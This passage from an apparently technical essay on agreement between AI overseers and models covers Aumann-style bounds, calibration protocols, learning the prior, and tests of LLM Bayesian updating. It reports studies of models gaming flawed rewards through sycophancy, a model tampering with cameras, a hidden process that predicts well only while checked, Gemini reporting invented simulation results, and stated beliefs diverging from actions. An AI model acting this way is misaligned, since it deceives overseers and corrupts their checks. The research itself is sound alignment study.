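The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences over all states. For single priors, $\nu$ is the distance between them, so in the spot-check example $\nu = \tfrac13+\tfrac13 = \tfrac23$, which is twice the total variation distance.

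The procedure has two stages. The agents first talk until their remaining probabilities are compatible with some common prior. They then adopt that prior and follow Aaronson's approach. The number of messages is at most of order

$$MN^2D + \frac{M^3N^7}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}$$

which for one task and two agents is of order $D + 1/(\varepsilon^2\delta^2)$. With both tolerances at 0.05, the second term is 160,000.

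The first term is usually far larger. A state describes everything relevant to the task, so $D$ grows exponentially with the number of details. If 40 yes-or-no features of a codebase matter, $D$ is $2^{40}$, or about 1.1 trillion. Sending that many messages at one a second would take about 35,000 years. $D$ appears because each informative message lets some agent distinguish states that it couldn't before, which can happen to an agent at most $D-1$ times. In the worst case, the parties continue until they have told each other everything they know.

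Nayebi's proof assumes that if two agents disagree, one of them will soon receive a surprising message. This step seems to need more than the paper states. It holds under a common prior, but not for the overseer with a prior of 1/3 and the model with a prior of 2/3. They know each other's priors and have no private evidence, so they never surprise each other, and no number of messages closes their gap. The upper bound is safest to apply where the parties still have enough unshared evidence to narrow down the state.

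Nayebi also proves lower bounds, which concern the hardest cases. For some tasks and priors, no method of communication can do with fewer than order $MN^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits. For one task, two agents and a tolerance of 0.05, this is only about 17 bits before constant factors, and $D$ doesn't appear in it. The number of states returns in a bound for a narrower class of methods:

$$MN^2\big[D\nu + \log(1/\varepsilon)\big]$$

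In this class, the agents first construct a common prior through a particular set of equations, and no single bit may change the likelihood of a message by more than a fixed factor. Nayebi considers these conditions natural. The dependence on $D$ is therefore proved necessary for one plausible kind of protocol, and a better protocol might avoid it.

Real agents can't calculate exactly, and their messages may be noisy. Nayebi assumes only that they can evaluate a given state and sample from one another's priors. They still reach agreement if the noise is suitably smooth, but the upper bound on the time this takes is exponential in $D$. Even with a common prior, one task and very loose tolerances of 1/2, two agents could need a number of steps with about 19 trillion digits to be hard for an observer to tell from perfect Bayesians. These are upper bounds for one procedure, and faster ones may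 exist.

Methods of this type can need at least about $1/\nu$ samples before the first message if two priors are $\nu$ apart. If an overseer and a model disagree only about a one-in-a-million situation in which the agent deletes a customer's database, they might need around a million samples to discover the disagreement. Nayebi concludes that oversight should concentrate on the states where mistakes are most harmful, and that developers should seek agreement on a small set of objectives rather than all human values.

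One criticism is that neither people nor AI systems are ideal Bayesians. Nayebi answers that studying ideal agents is the purpose of the exercise, and argues in a June 2026 talk that people should avoid in practice whatever is inefficient even for ideal agents. This is a fair defense of idealizing the agents, but the lower bounds also use worst-case tasks and priors. A particular review may therefore take much less effort, especially if its states have a structure that the parties can exploit. Another objection is that the parties may need to agree only on what to do. Nayebi replies that the framework already covers this case by making the function 1 for the best action and 0 for others. Nayebi also argues that earlier proposals hide the problem. For example, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a formal model of value learning, implicitly gives the human and the machine a common prior.

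### Replacing the prior with a track record

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) requires only a form of calibration over many cases, not a common prior or Bayesian reasoning. Its example is a doctor working with a diagnostic model. The model has learned from far more patients, but the doctor can see how a patient reacts to touch. For each patient, the doctor and the model take turns stating a probability until their probabilities are within $\varepsilon$ of each other, and then both learn the true outcome.

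The requirement, "conversation calibration", applies to each round of the exchange. For example, when the overseer says 1/3 and the model then replies 2/3, the work must turn out to be sound in two thirds of such cases. The same must hold for every other pair of numbers, and for the overseer's replies to the model. To meet this condition, a party must use any useful information in the other's last statement, but it can still ignore evidence of its own.

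As in Aaronson's argument, each large disagreement then improves accuracy, which limits how long disagreement can last. Suppose the model says 2/3 and the overseer answers 1/3. If the overseer is calibrated, a third of those cases are sound, so the overseer's answer has a lower average squared error than the model's by $(1/3)^2 = 1/9$. Similarly, every reply that differs from the previous answer by at least $\varepsilon$ lowers the average squared error by at least $\varepsilon^2$. Since that error lies between 0 and 1, the parties come within $\varepsilon$ of each other in at most $1/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ rounds in all but a fraction $\delta$ of cases, given enough cases. This is the same bound as Aaronson's. Collina and colleagues also show that Bayesians with a correct common prior automatically satisfy their condition.

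People may find it easier to say "approve" or "reject" than to give probabilities. If the parties exchange only recommended actions and satisfy a matching form of calibration, the bound improves to $1/(\varepsilon\delta)$, or 400 rounds when both tolerances are 0.05. The parties agree when each thinks the other's recommendation is at most $\varepsilon$ worse than its own. This bound doesn't depend on the number of possible outcomes, which is a large gain over a bound that grows with $D$.

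Collina and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that turns any predictive model into a partner that meets the calibration condition, whoever the other party is. Longer conversations produce more accurate answers, whereas Aumann's theorem concerns only whether the parties agree. *Collaborative Prediction: Tractable Information Aggregation via Agreement* (2025), a follow-up, builds on the same condition.

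In exchange, a calibrated pair gives up the guarantee that a Bayesian pair has about a single case, such as a particular batch of code. It can expect to agree only about most batches in a long series. The series may have to be very long. With two actions, two outcomes and both tolerances at 0.05, the number of cases the paper proves sufficient is on the order of 40 million, before constant factors, even if both sides run its algorithm.

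The parties must also learn the true answer after each case. They can when a later test confirms a diagnosis or when code soon passes or fails in use, but not when a fault stays hidden for years or when no observation would settle the question. Finally, the algorithm calibrates only the model's side. The overseer has to meet the condition without its help, in every round and for each number the model might have just stated.

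## The case for giving the model the human's prior

For some questions nobody learns the true answer, so neither a track record nor more evidence can correct an overseer or a model that started out wrong. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, argued in 2020 that developers should deal with this by changing the model's prior. The model would then draw the same conclusions from its training data that a person would draw if they could read all of it.

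### A prior that nobody chose

Christiano's *Learning the prior* (2020) gives examples of a network's learning bias, including a preference for small weights and for whatever the training procedure reaches most easily. These preferences are very different from what a thoughtful person would believe after studying the same data. Christiano thinks this difference makes networks need more data than they should and generalize in ways people wouldn't endorse.

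Defenders of the optimistic thesis would answer that enough data corrects a bad prior. Christiano accepts this for very broad priors that give each other some positive weight, because the total disagreement between their forecasts is then bounded. But the bound applies only to forecasts of what is actually observed. If a model predicts what Alice will say next, overseers can check the prediction against what she says. The model may represent her thoughts in order to make that prediction, but overseers cannot tell from any transcript whether it would answer correctly if asked what she was thinking.

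Suppose developers train a model on questions whose answers people can check and questions whose answers they can't, and reward answers to the latter for being plausible and consistent. The model could earn the reward by reporting its best estimate, or by giving whatever answer will look best to the people scoring it. Both policies do equally well on everything people can check. Christiano suspects that the second policy is simpler for a network to represent, in which case a bias towards simplicity would favour it.

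Christiano gives two reasons to treat this as a safety problem. The first is competition between AI systems. People care about many things they can't measure, such as whether a plan will leave society better off in a century. A system pursuing something easy to measure could make fuller use of what networks learn than a system trying to help people with such a plan. The second is that a network with a poor prior may predict best by developing an internal process that has a better prior and reasons its way to good predictions. That process might have some other goal and predict well only while someone is checking. It would have no advantage over a network that had the right prior from the start. Christiano didn't know how serious either problem would be in practice, but thought there was a reasonable chance that both would matter.

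### From a forecaster to a body of notes

Suppose a developer has past forecasting questions with known answers and wants answers to new questions about the coming years. If there aren't many questions of either kind, the developer can hire someone to study the old ones and answer the new ones. If there are too many new questions, the person can answer a random sample, and a network can learn to imitate those answers and answer the rest. Because the person has already used their judgement to generalize from the past to the future, the network only has to handle questions like the ones it trained on, which networks do well.

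The full proposal is for cases where there is also too much old data for anyone to read. It condenses the data into notes, denoted $z$, which might contain forecasting methods, background assumptions and estimates of important quantities. Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano, described a simplified four-step version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (2021).

1. People judge how plausible different candidate notes are. Few people could put a probability on a long document, so they compare two at a time, and a model learns to predict their judgements.
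2. People look at single examples from the old data and judge how probable the known answer is if the notes are true. A second model learns to predict these judgements.
3. A search looks for the notes with the best combined score. As it reaches new kinds of notes, people judge some of those too, and developers retrain both models.
4. People use the winning notes to answer a random sample of the new questions. A third model learns to imitate their answers and then answers the other new questions.

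With $D$ for the old data and $P_H$ for the person's probabilities, the search in step 3 looks for

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \Big[\ln P_H(z) + \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \ln P_H(y \mid x, z)\Big]$$

where $x$ is a question and $y$ its known answer. This is Bayes' rule in logarithms. The first term is the prior and the sum is the likelihood, so the winning notes are the ones the person would find most probable after reading all the data. The sum treats the answers as independent once the notes are given, just as the original example treated the spot checks as independent given whether the work was sound. Nobody has to look at more than one example at a time.

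Choosing a single best set of notes discards uncertainty, so Christiano intended the notes to express it, for instance by giving a range for an infection rate. The first term then becomes minus the KL divergence between the notes and the person's prior. If the second term averages log probabilities over the hypotheses the notes allow, the highest-scoring notes match the person's full posterior exactly.

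People can already ask a model to explain its predictions, but the explanation may have little to do with how the model made them. Here, the notes score well only if people can use them to make accurate predictions.

The last step still relies on a network to imitate people, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a commenter on Christiano's post, objected that this allows rare disasters. Suppose the network learns from $N$ human answers and then answers $10N$ questions. If it gives a catastrophic answer once in every $10N$ questions on average, it has about a 90% chance of giving none in training and about a 63% chance of giving at least one in use. Christiano agreed that the scheme guarantees good performance only on average and that developers would need other methods to prevent rare failures.

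### Two rules that fit every photograph

Barnes illustrates the idea with photographs of dogs. All the huskies in the training set are on snow, so two rules fit equally well. One is that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that resembles a wolf. The other is that a photograph shows a husky if its lower half is mostly white. A person would find the second rule absurd, but nothing in particular would stop a network from learning it.

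Suppose the training set has 200 photographs, 100 of huskies on snow and 100 of other breeds on grass. Each rule gives every correct label a probability of 0.95. The person's prior is 0.99 for the wolf rule and 0.01 for the snow rule. The network's prior is 0.2 for the wolf rule and 0.8 for the snow rule, perhaps because white pixels are easier to detect. The table shows the scores from the formula above under each prior.

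| Rule | Fit to the photographs | Score with the person's prior | Score with the network's prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resembles a wolf | −10.26 | −10.27 | −11.87 |
| White lower half | −10.26 | −14.86 | −10.48 |

Both rules fit the first 200 photographs equally well, so only the prior determines which is more probable. The next photograph shows a husky on grass. Averaged over the two rules, the probability that it is a husky is 0.94 under the person's prior and 0.23 under the network's. Another million photographs like the first 200 would leave both figures unchanged.

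One labelled photograph of a husky on grass would change the network's answer. It would multiply the odds on the wolf rule by 0.95/0.05 = 19, raising the network's probability for that rule from 0.2 to 0.83, and a second would raise it to 0.99. Barnes acknowledges that dog breeds are a poor use for the method, since a developer could give the labellers a guidebook. The case for changing the prior is strongest where nobody can supply examples that distinguish between the rules, as photographs of huskies on grass would here.

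### Notes that hold as much as a network

A few sentences can distinguish two rules about huskies, but to compete with an ordinary network, the notes would have to contain nearly everything useful the network had learned from the data. Barnes doubts that text could hold all of it. Written instructions that let a blind person classify photographs would have to explain how to find edges and shapes pixel by pixel, and people understand vision far better than protein folding. Searching over long texts is also hard because text has no gradient, the slope information that training uses to adjust a network's weights.

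Barnes suggests that the notes could instead be a network with captions, such as "this neuron detects dog ears". To classify a photograph, a person would run the network, see that the detectors for ears, tail and fluffy coat had responded, and conclude that the photograph showed a husky. But if someone wrongly captions the snow detector "husky", the network still fits the training photographs just as well. The person is supposed to use their prior to catch this error, because they could see that snow alone triggered the "husky" output.

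Nobody knows whether captions could let a person use everything in a large network. Some encouraging evidence comes from OpenAI Microscope, a public collection of images showing what the parts of several vision networks respond to. Barnes reports that using the collection taught the team behind it a lot about telling dog breeds apart.

To deal with the length of the notes, Christiano originally proposed that AI assistants could help people consult them, even if they were as long as a library. The assistants might break a question into smaller ones or argue about which passages mattered. A model could also write each passage only when someone asked for it, so the full notes would never exist. About a year later, Christiano was less optimistic about such compression, because the notes would probably have to be about as large as the network's weights and have a similar structure. Finding notes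 that people could reason with might therefore be as hard as understanding the network.

### Putting a probability on the notes

Even people who could read all the notes would struggle to say how likely they were to all be true. Geoffrey Irving, in *Learning the smooth prior* (2022), illustrates this with four slightly different wordings of the claim that huskies are large, fluffy and wolf-like, and a fifth statement that tomatoes are usually red. Suppose each has a probability of 0.9. The four wordings are almost certain to be true or false together, so their joint probability is also about 0.9. Adding the statement about tomatoes lowers it to about 0.81. Someone who treated all five as independent would get 0.59.

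The error grows with repetition. A hundred wordings of the husky claim still have a joint probability of about 0.9, but multiplying their probabilities gives 0.00003. On the table's logarithmic scale, that mistake lowers the score by more than 10 points, while only 4.6 points separated the wolf rule from the snow rule under the person's prior. A sensible rule that appears a hundred times in the notes could therefore score lower than an absurd one that appears once.

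People also can't simply delete the duplicates, because a network that generates notes can move from the husky statement to the tomato statement through many small changes of wording, without a clear point where one claim becomes another. Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, hoped that judgements about a few statements at a time might be enough to calculate the probability of the whole, but did not know how to make that assumption precise.

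Judgements about pairs are not always enough. For example, there might be four equally likely cases, with statement A true in cases 1 and 2 and statement B true in cases 1 and 3. If statement C is true in cases 1 and 4, the probability that all three are true is 1/4, because they are all true in case 1. If C is true in cases 2 and 3 instead, that probability is zero. In both versions each statement has probability 1/2 and each pair has joint probability 1/4, so a person who judged only single statements and pairs couldn't tell the versions apart.

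An AI system could exploit this through what Irving calls a "lie via normalization". For example, the notes might contain a hundred statements, each attributing the same fault to a different software library, and only one can be right. A person who sees a few at a time might accept a probability of 10% for each, although the hundred probabilities would add up to 1,000%.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, suggested letting two AI systems argue about the probability of the notes. They would split the notes in half, find the half on which their estimates differed, and repeat until they disagreed about a single sentence. Irving replied that the probability of the last sentence still depends on all the others, so a person could judge it only if it depended mostly on a few of them. Shah thought that ordinary debates with a large library to quote from would face the same difficulty. Irving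 answered that a method could work for some questions and not for others, and that nobody had yet written down one that worked here.

Evan Hubinger, who published the exchange, suggested letting each side point out that its opponent would have said something inconsistent in a different debate. This could expose the overcommitted probabilities in the library example if the inconsistency were short enough to show to a person.

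### Hidden content and the nearest experiment

The search selects notes for their effect on predictions, which may not come from what the notes appear to mean. Christiano argued that the notes should stay readable because their only purpose is to help a person predict. But the search mostly relies on models that imitate people, so it could find wording that influences those models in ways a human reader would miss.

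In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (February 2026) found wording of this kind when they stored what a language model learned as written instructions instead of changes to its weights. One model tried a set of instructions on many examples, a reward function scored the results, and another model proposed better instructions. The researchers used three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, the model received a higher reward for endorsing the mistaken or speculative ideas of users who had trusted AI advice uncritically, and for correcting users who were sceptical.

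The optimized instructions described this strategy explicitly, telling the model to infer from a user's history whether the user was a sceptic or a believer and to debunk or confirm the idea accordingly. In all three tasks, instructions that produced frequent cheating usually described it. Models that had learned to cheat at similar rates through reinforcement learning, which changes the weights, mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning. When the researchers had a language model remove the passages about cheating from the instructions, cheating generally fell and performance on the intended task improved.

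Sometimes, however, the remaining text still encouraged cheating. Some multiple-choice questions came with a fake grading script that contained a wrong answer. The model copied that answer more often when its instructions merely described it as a "logic engine" designed to work with a grading script. In the task with trusting users, a leftover list of jargon such as "quantum" and "surveillance" tended to bring back pseudoscientific agreement. The model still cheated less than before the edits. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful human reader could spot such passages, though this is more plausible for a page of instructions than for notes the size of a network.

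In two of the three tasks, no set of readable instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. This matters for Christiano's proposal because developers may not adopt a safer way of learning if it produces weaker systems.

The experiment tested only part of the idea. A person who deletes bad instructions is applying a crude prior, but the search did not favour instructions that people would find plausible. A model, not a person, used the text to answer questions, and the experiment was not designed to test whether people's judgements would carry over to a new kind of question. In June 2026, a commenter on the paper said it was very similar to imitative generalization and knew of no empirical work on that proposal. No one appears to have published a test of the full procedure since then.

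Theoretical work moved towards the more general problem of getting a model to report information that humans can't see. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what cameras will show and a planner that picks actions leading to good-looking footage. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras, and the model may represent the tampering even though the footage won't reveal it. Human-readable notes are one possible way to get the model to report it. Fine-tuning models to imitate a Bayesian reasoner and modelling the beliefs of human evaluators are related lines of work, but neither tests Christiano's scheme.

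### Whose prior should govern

Shah also doubted that developers would need to give models a human prior. Training a system to generalize as people do doesn't guarantee that it will, since it might have another goal and give human-like answers only to achieve it. Developers need a way to prevent this no matter which prior they use, and Shah thought the same methods might also solve the problem of unsafe priors. This is a good reply to the worry about goal-directed processes inside a network, but it is less convincing for the husky on grass, where the network could be honest and still use the snow rule.

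People and language models generalize differently in at least one simple task. *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) used a game in which players see one to four numbers and decide which other numbers up to 100 belong with them. After seeing a single number, people accepted some of its neighbours and some numbers that shared a rule with it, such as multiples of 5. OpenAI's o1-mini mostly accepted only the number it had seen. With four examples, as the optimistic thesis would predict, o1-mini matched a Bayesian model that reproduces human answers well about as closely as people did.

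The researchers fitted a prior to each side's answers. The prior for people put 90% of its weight on mathematical rules and 10% on ranges of nearby numbers, while the prior for o1-mini put all of its weight on rules. People and o1-mini differed more in how they used a prior. A version of the Bayesian model with no prior described o1-mini best and people worst. So a developer who wanted human-like guesses might have to change how the model uses a prior as well as which prior it has. The study tested only models from 2024, and it measured how they respond to examples in a prompt, not the learning bias that Christiano wants to replace.

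The number game doesn't show that the human way of generalizing is better. A commenter on Barnes's post argued that people are bad at assigning priors even to fairly simple statements, and that this is the main reason they need science. The reply was that science mostly supplies data, and that people still need a prior to choose among the infinitely many theories that fit it. The proposal uses the best prior people can reach with help from AI systems, rather than anyone's first guess. If people came to think the network's prior was better, they could adopt it.

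This reply assumes that people can tell when the network's prior is better. They can't tell from the data when only the prior favors one rule over another. If the label "husky" in Barnes's example really depended on the snow, the person would remain 99% sure of the wrong rule after any number of photographs like the first 200. A model with the same prior would make the same mistake, so it would agree with the overseer, but the overseer would have lost a second opinion that might have revealed the error.

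Human overseers also differ in their priors. Christiano's standard is that people would endorse the prior on reflection and that a network shouldn't be able to learn another prior that predictably does better. Two careful overseers could each meet that standard with different priors, and a developer would still have to decide whose prior the model should use.

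## Do language models update as the theorems assume?

The theorems on merging and agreement assume that the model holds probabilities and revises them by Bayes' rule. Researchers have tested this assumption in three ways. Some check coherence, meaning whether a model's probabilities obey the rules of probability. Some give the model a prior and likelihoods and check whether it works out the right posterior. Others check whether a model's decisions match the probabilities it states. A model can pass any one of these tests and fail the other two.

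### Whether the probabilities fit together

Filbry and colleagues tested coherence by looking for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. In separate conversations, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a Democrat a 50% chance of winning the 2028 US presidential election and a candidate who is not a Democrat a 55% chance. Anyone who paid those prices would spend \$1.05 on two bets that together return exactly \$1. The model also gave a 60% chance that Russia would control at least 70% of Donbas by the end of October 2026, but an 80% chance that it would control at least 75%. It put the chance of at least 1,000 deaths in a direct conflict between India and Pakistan at 3%, but at 10% when asked about a death toll in four figures.

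As the opening section described, such errors were common when each question had its own conversation and rare when the questions shared one. The design probably exaggerates the contrast. The researchers sampled answers with some randomness and counted every mismatch, so a model that answered 50% and then 52% to the same question would fail. Some of the paired questions also differed slightly in meaning, since a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. Within one conversation, a model can subtract its previous answer of 50% from 100% without having a settled view about the election.

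Still, the result matters for the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, which compares the overseer's prior $H$ with a single prior $M$ for the model. If the model starts each conversation with a somewhat different $M$, evidence in one conversation may bring the overseer and the model into agreement without affecting what the model will report in the next.

### Working out the posterior

To test updating itself, Filbry and colleagues built ProteinWorld, a set of invented problems in which an unknown protein belongs to one of eight classes. The model receives a prior and an exact statistical description of each class. It then chooses six experiments, one at a time, and states its probabilities after each result. A program can calculate the correct posterior at every step.

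The researchers also had models play Twenty Questions, identifying an animal from yes-or-no answers. Nobody can write down correct likelihoods for every animal and every question, so they applied Bayes' rule to the model's own likelihoods. This tests whether the model's beliefs are consistent with one another, even if it is wrong about animals.

Five open-weight models first had to state their probabilities immediately, without any intermediate reasoning. By the end of both games, each model placed at least 30 percentage points less probability on the true answer than a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments. In Twenty Questions, the weaker models ended with close to zero probability on the true answer.

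A small example with four equally likely proteins shows the kind of error the better models made. One measurement was about 29 times as probable for a protein called Xylocorein as for one called Nebulase, and it practically ruled out the other two. The correct posteriors were therefore 0.967 for Xylocorein and 0.033 for Nebulase. Gemma 4 31B, a 2026 model from Google, gave 0.643 and 0.357. It ranked the proteins correctly but treated a likelihood ratio of about 29 as if it were 1.8.

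When the researchers let the same model reason first, it gave exactly 0.967 and 0.033. The three models that could reason came close to the correct posterior throughout the simple version of ProteinWorld, and Gemma 4 31B identified the proteins as well as the Bayesian program did. The three models' remaining mistakes came from arithmetic errors or from running out of space before finishing. In Twenty Questions, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for about ten questions.

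The harder version of ProteinWorld has no formula for the likelihoods, so the practical way to find them is to simulate. The table shows what Gemini 2.5 Pro did with one such problem after two experiments.

| Protein | Correct posterior | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
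| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0.000 | 0.266 |

Without a way to run code, Gemini recognized that it needed a simulation, described one it had not run, and reported invented results. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it reasoned from each protein's average properties and gave two proteins, including Luminase, a probability of zero. A party that still considered Luminase possible could therefore not have counted on its beliefs merging with Gemini's. Once Gemini could run code, it wrote a correct simulation with a million samples and nearly matched the right answer.

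Not every model invented output. Gemma 4 31B identified that it couldn't run code and approximated the answer by hand. But inventing output is a bad failure for overseers. The model that invented the 0.847 set the problem up correctly and named the right method, so a reader who checked only the explanation would have had little reason to distrust the number.

### Over-updating, under-updating and losing the prior

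Other studies found larger errors, in different directions. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested seven models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with between 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. They showed each model 100 flips of a biased coin, one at a time, and asked it after each flip to predict the next. They compared the answers with those of a Bayesian who starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely.

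The models usually updated in the right direction, but the smaller ones tended to stay too close to one half, and the larger ones often moved too far towards 0 or 1. Larger models were better at inferring hidden facts in the benchmark's other tasks, such as what type of film viewer had produced a series of ratings. But they didn't reliably use what they had inferred to predict how the viewer would rate another film.

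Some of the over-updating may come from how the researchers measured the models' beliefs. They took the probability that a model assigned to answering "heads" as its estimate of the chance of heads. But if a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the best single prediction for every flip is heads. A model trained to give the best answer could therefore put nearly all its probability on "heads" even if it had estimated the coin's bias correctly.

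Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) found in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* that base models update less than the theorem requires. Base models have been trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. In one example, the model reads an unfinished statement about the speaker's favourite author, which could end with Shakespeare or Jane Austen. The evidence is a sentence in which the speaker says they prefer social observers. The researchers measured how much this sentence shifted the model's odds between the two authors. They compared that shift with the likelihood ratio, which they calculated from the probability the model assigned to the sentence after each author's name.

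Across 6,460 such comparisons per model, the correlation between the actual and the expected shift rose with model size, from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with 15 billion parameters. Even that Qwen model shifted in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time. A perfect Bayesian would have a slope of 1 between the two shifts, measured in log odds, but the slope was below 0.5 for every model in the paper's main comparison. The researchers suspect that the low slopes are related to how improbable their evidence sentences are as text. Noise could also flatten the slope, because a sentence's probability depends on its wording as well as its meaning.

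With a slope of 0.48, a passed spot check would multiply a model's odds by about 1.95 instead of 4. After five net passes, one that started at 2/3 would be at 0.983 instead of 0.9995. It would still approach certainty but would need about twice as many net passes to reach the same probability. Consistent under-updating therefore delays agreement without preventing it, and occasional updates in the wrong direction do no lasting harm if the errors average out.

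*AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which AI agents search datasets for findings that would surprise a language model. A test added in February 2026 examined whether the model could combine its prior with new evidence unaided. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, initially gave a probability of 0.96 to the claim that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. After reading 25 facts supporting the claim and 25 contradicting it, the model gave 0.51, as though it had no prior. The system's own procedure, which combines the model's answers before and after seeing the evidence, gave 0.74.

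The procedure gives 0.74 because it weights the two sets of answers equally, which puts the result about halfway between 0.96 and 0.51. If the 50 facts were independent and equally strong, the factors on each side would cancel and Bayes' rule would leave the probability at 0.96. By that standard, the model was further off than the comparison with 0.74 suggests. But this was one claim and one model, and the model may have answered a different question, about what the listed facts showed.

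In the spot-check example, a model that dropped its prior would behave as if it had started at 1/2, so it would begin closer to the overseer. But it would also discard whatever it had learned from code reviews in its training data, and that knowledge may be the main reason for consulting it.

### Why the studies disagree

The age of the models explains part of the difference. The coin and health experiments used models from 2024, and some of Imran and colleagues' models are older. In ProteinWorld, the weaker models guessed roughly at random when they couldn't reason, while newer ones at least found the most likely protein. Filbry and colleagues also reimplemented BED-LLM, a system that keeps the belief calculations outside the model because earlier models did them badly. In Twenty Questions, the system no longer consistently beat a current reasoning model given a simple instruction.

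Reasoning probably matters more, because turning it on in the same model changed the ProteinWorld results so much. In both the coin experiment and the study of base models, the researchers read the model's probabilities before it had a chance to reason. People also do badly at multiplying likelihoods in their heads, so these experiments measure something closer to a first impression than a considered judgement.

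The way researchers ask for a probability can also change the result. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked models for a prior, likelihoods and a posterior, then measured how far the posterior was from the one Bayes' rule implied. For GPT-4o-mini, the typical error was 0.20 when they asked for percentages directly and 0.42 when they asked how many times out of ten it would call the statement true. Agarwal and colleagues had a related problem with repeated true-or-false questions, because a model that is only fairly confident may answer "true" nearly every time. They switched to five options, from "definitely false" to "definitely true".

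The tasks also differ in whether the model is given the likelihoods. ProteinWorld states every likelihood as a number or a formula, so the model only has to recognize Bayes' rule and do the arithmetic. Facts about health and lifespan come with no such numbers, so the model has to judge how strong each one is as evidence. The best results therefore show that recent models with reasoning and code can carry out an update that someone else has specified. An overseer who gives a model a log of checks, an error message and a colleague's comment also needs it to judge how strong each piece of evidence is.

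### Whether a model acts on the belief it states

An overseer may learn a model's beliefs from its reports, but the consequences come from its actions. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared reported beliefs with actions in simplified medical diagnosis tasks. They asked a model for the probability that a patient had a condition and then, in a separate conversation, asked it to choose an action for the same patient.

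Suppose the model states a 30% probability of illness for each of a hundred patients and decides to treat some of them. If 30% reflects all its information about whether each patient is ill, the treated patients should be ill as often as the untreated ones. If they are ill more often, the decisions drew on information that the stated probability left out. The researchers can run this test without knowing what the model values. A strong dislike of missed diagnoses could explain why the model treats patients at 30%, but not why the patients it treats are ill more often than the others. The researchers also checked whether the model's choices shifted consistently towards actions suited to illness as its stated probability rose.

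Yamin and colleagues found that the models' decisions carried information missing from their stated probabilities, although the discrepancy was small for the strongest models. The models were not necessarily hiding anything, because noise in their reports would also leave out information, and Filbry and colleagues' results suggest that stated probabilities vary between conversations. An overseer can also compare a model's decisions with its stated probabilities when reviewing its work. If a model rates two patches at 2/3 but asks for more tests on only one of them, that request may be worth more attention than the ratings.

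### Training a model on a Bayesian's guesses

Developers can also train models to update better. Linlu Qiu and colleagues (2026) did this with a game in which an assistant recommends flights to a user without being told the user's preferences. In each of five rounds, the assistant gets three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, recommends one, and is then told which one the user preferred. A Bayesian program can keep a probability for every possible set of preferences and recommend the flight with the highest expected value.

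Qiu and colleagues trained one copy of a model to give the flights the user preferred and another to give the Bayesian program's recommendations, which are sometimes wrong. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compared the two, mainly using Gemma 2 9B. The copy trained on the program's recommendations agreed with the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the copy trained on the user's preferences. The original model was close to the 33% expected by chance.

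Imperfect guesses make better training material than correct answers, probably because the correct answer in an early round often depends on preferences the user hasn't yet revealed. A model can't learn from such an answer how much to conclude from the evidence so far, whereas the Bayesian program's guess depends only on that evidence. The comparison favours the first copy somewhat, since it measures agreement with the program whose guesses that copy was trained on. But the first copy's errors also looked more Bayesian. When it chose wrongly, it gave the program's second choice an average probability of 52% and the last choice 17%, compared with 48% and 26% for the other copy.

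Tsvilodub and colleagues then examined the networks with probes, which are simple statistical models that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity. They recovered approximations of the Bayesian program's prior and posterior from the middle layers of both trained copies, more accurately from the copy trained on the program's guesses. They found almost no sign of the prior or posterior in the original model.

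A probe can find a belief that the network never uses, so the researchers also inserted the pattern of activity for a particular belief, such as a strong preference for cheap flights, and checked whether the recommendation changed exactly when it should have. The copy trained on the program's guesses scored 0.77 and the copy trained on right answers scored 0.52, where chance is about 0.5. A random pattern of the same strength had almost no effect. In the upper layers, a probe could still read the belief, but altering it there no longer changed the recommendation.

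Transplanting beliefs between the copies moved both scores to 0.61. The copy trained on right answers therefore did better with the other copy's beliefs, but still used them less well than the other copy did. In a further test, an ordinary program chose the flight using the beliefs that the probes had found. This raised agreement from 69% to 78% for the copy trained on right answers, but only from 84% to 86% for the other copy. The larger gain suggests that training on right answers had left the model with information about the user that it wasn't acting on.

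The pattern also held for two other small models, from the Llama and Qwen families. But all the tests used the same flight game, which has a short list of possible preferences and a known Bayesian answer. The finding about the upper layers may be the most useful for an overseer, because it means that reading a belief from a network's activity doesn't establish that the network relies on it.

### When the gap closes without evidence

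A model may also change what it reports because it has learned to please the user, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. This can look exactly like merging because the gap between the overseer's probability and the model's shrinks, even though neither has learned anything about the code.

A model that moves towards the user's opinion may be sycophantic, or it may be rationally treating that opinion as evidence. Atwell and colleagues separate the two with three versions of each question. The first gives the model some evidence and asks for a probability. The second adds that a named third person believes the outcome will occur. The third attributes that belief to the user instead. The change in probability from the first version to the second measures how much weight the model gives an opinion as evidence, and any further change in the third comes from the opinion being the user's.

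They applied this to questions about how conversations would end, whether actions were moral and whether behaviour would be acceptable in a given country. The table converts their main results into factors by which the odds changed. For comparison, a passed spot check changes the odds by a factor of 4.

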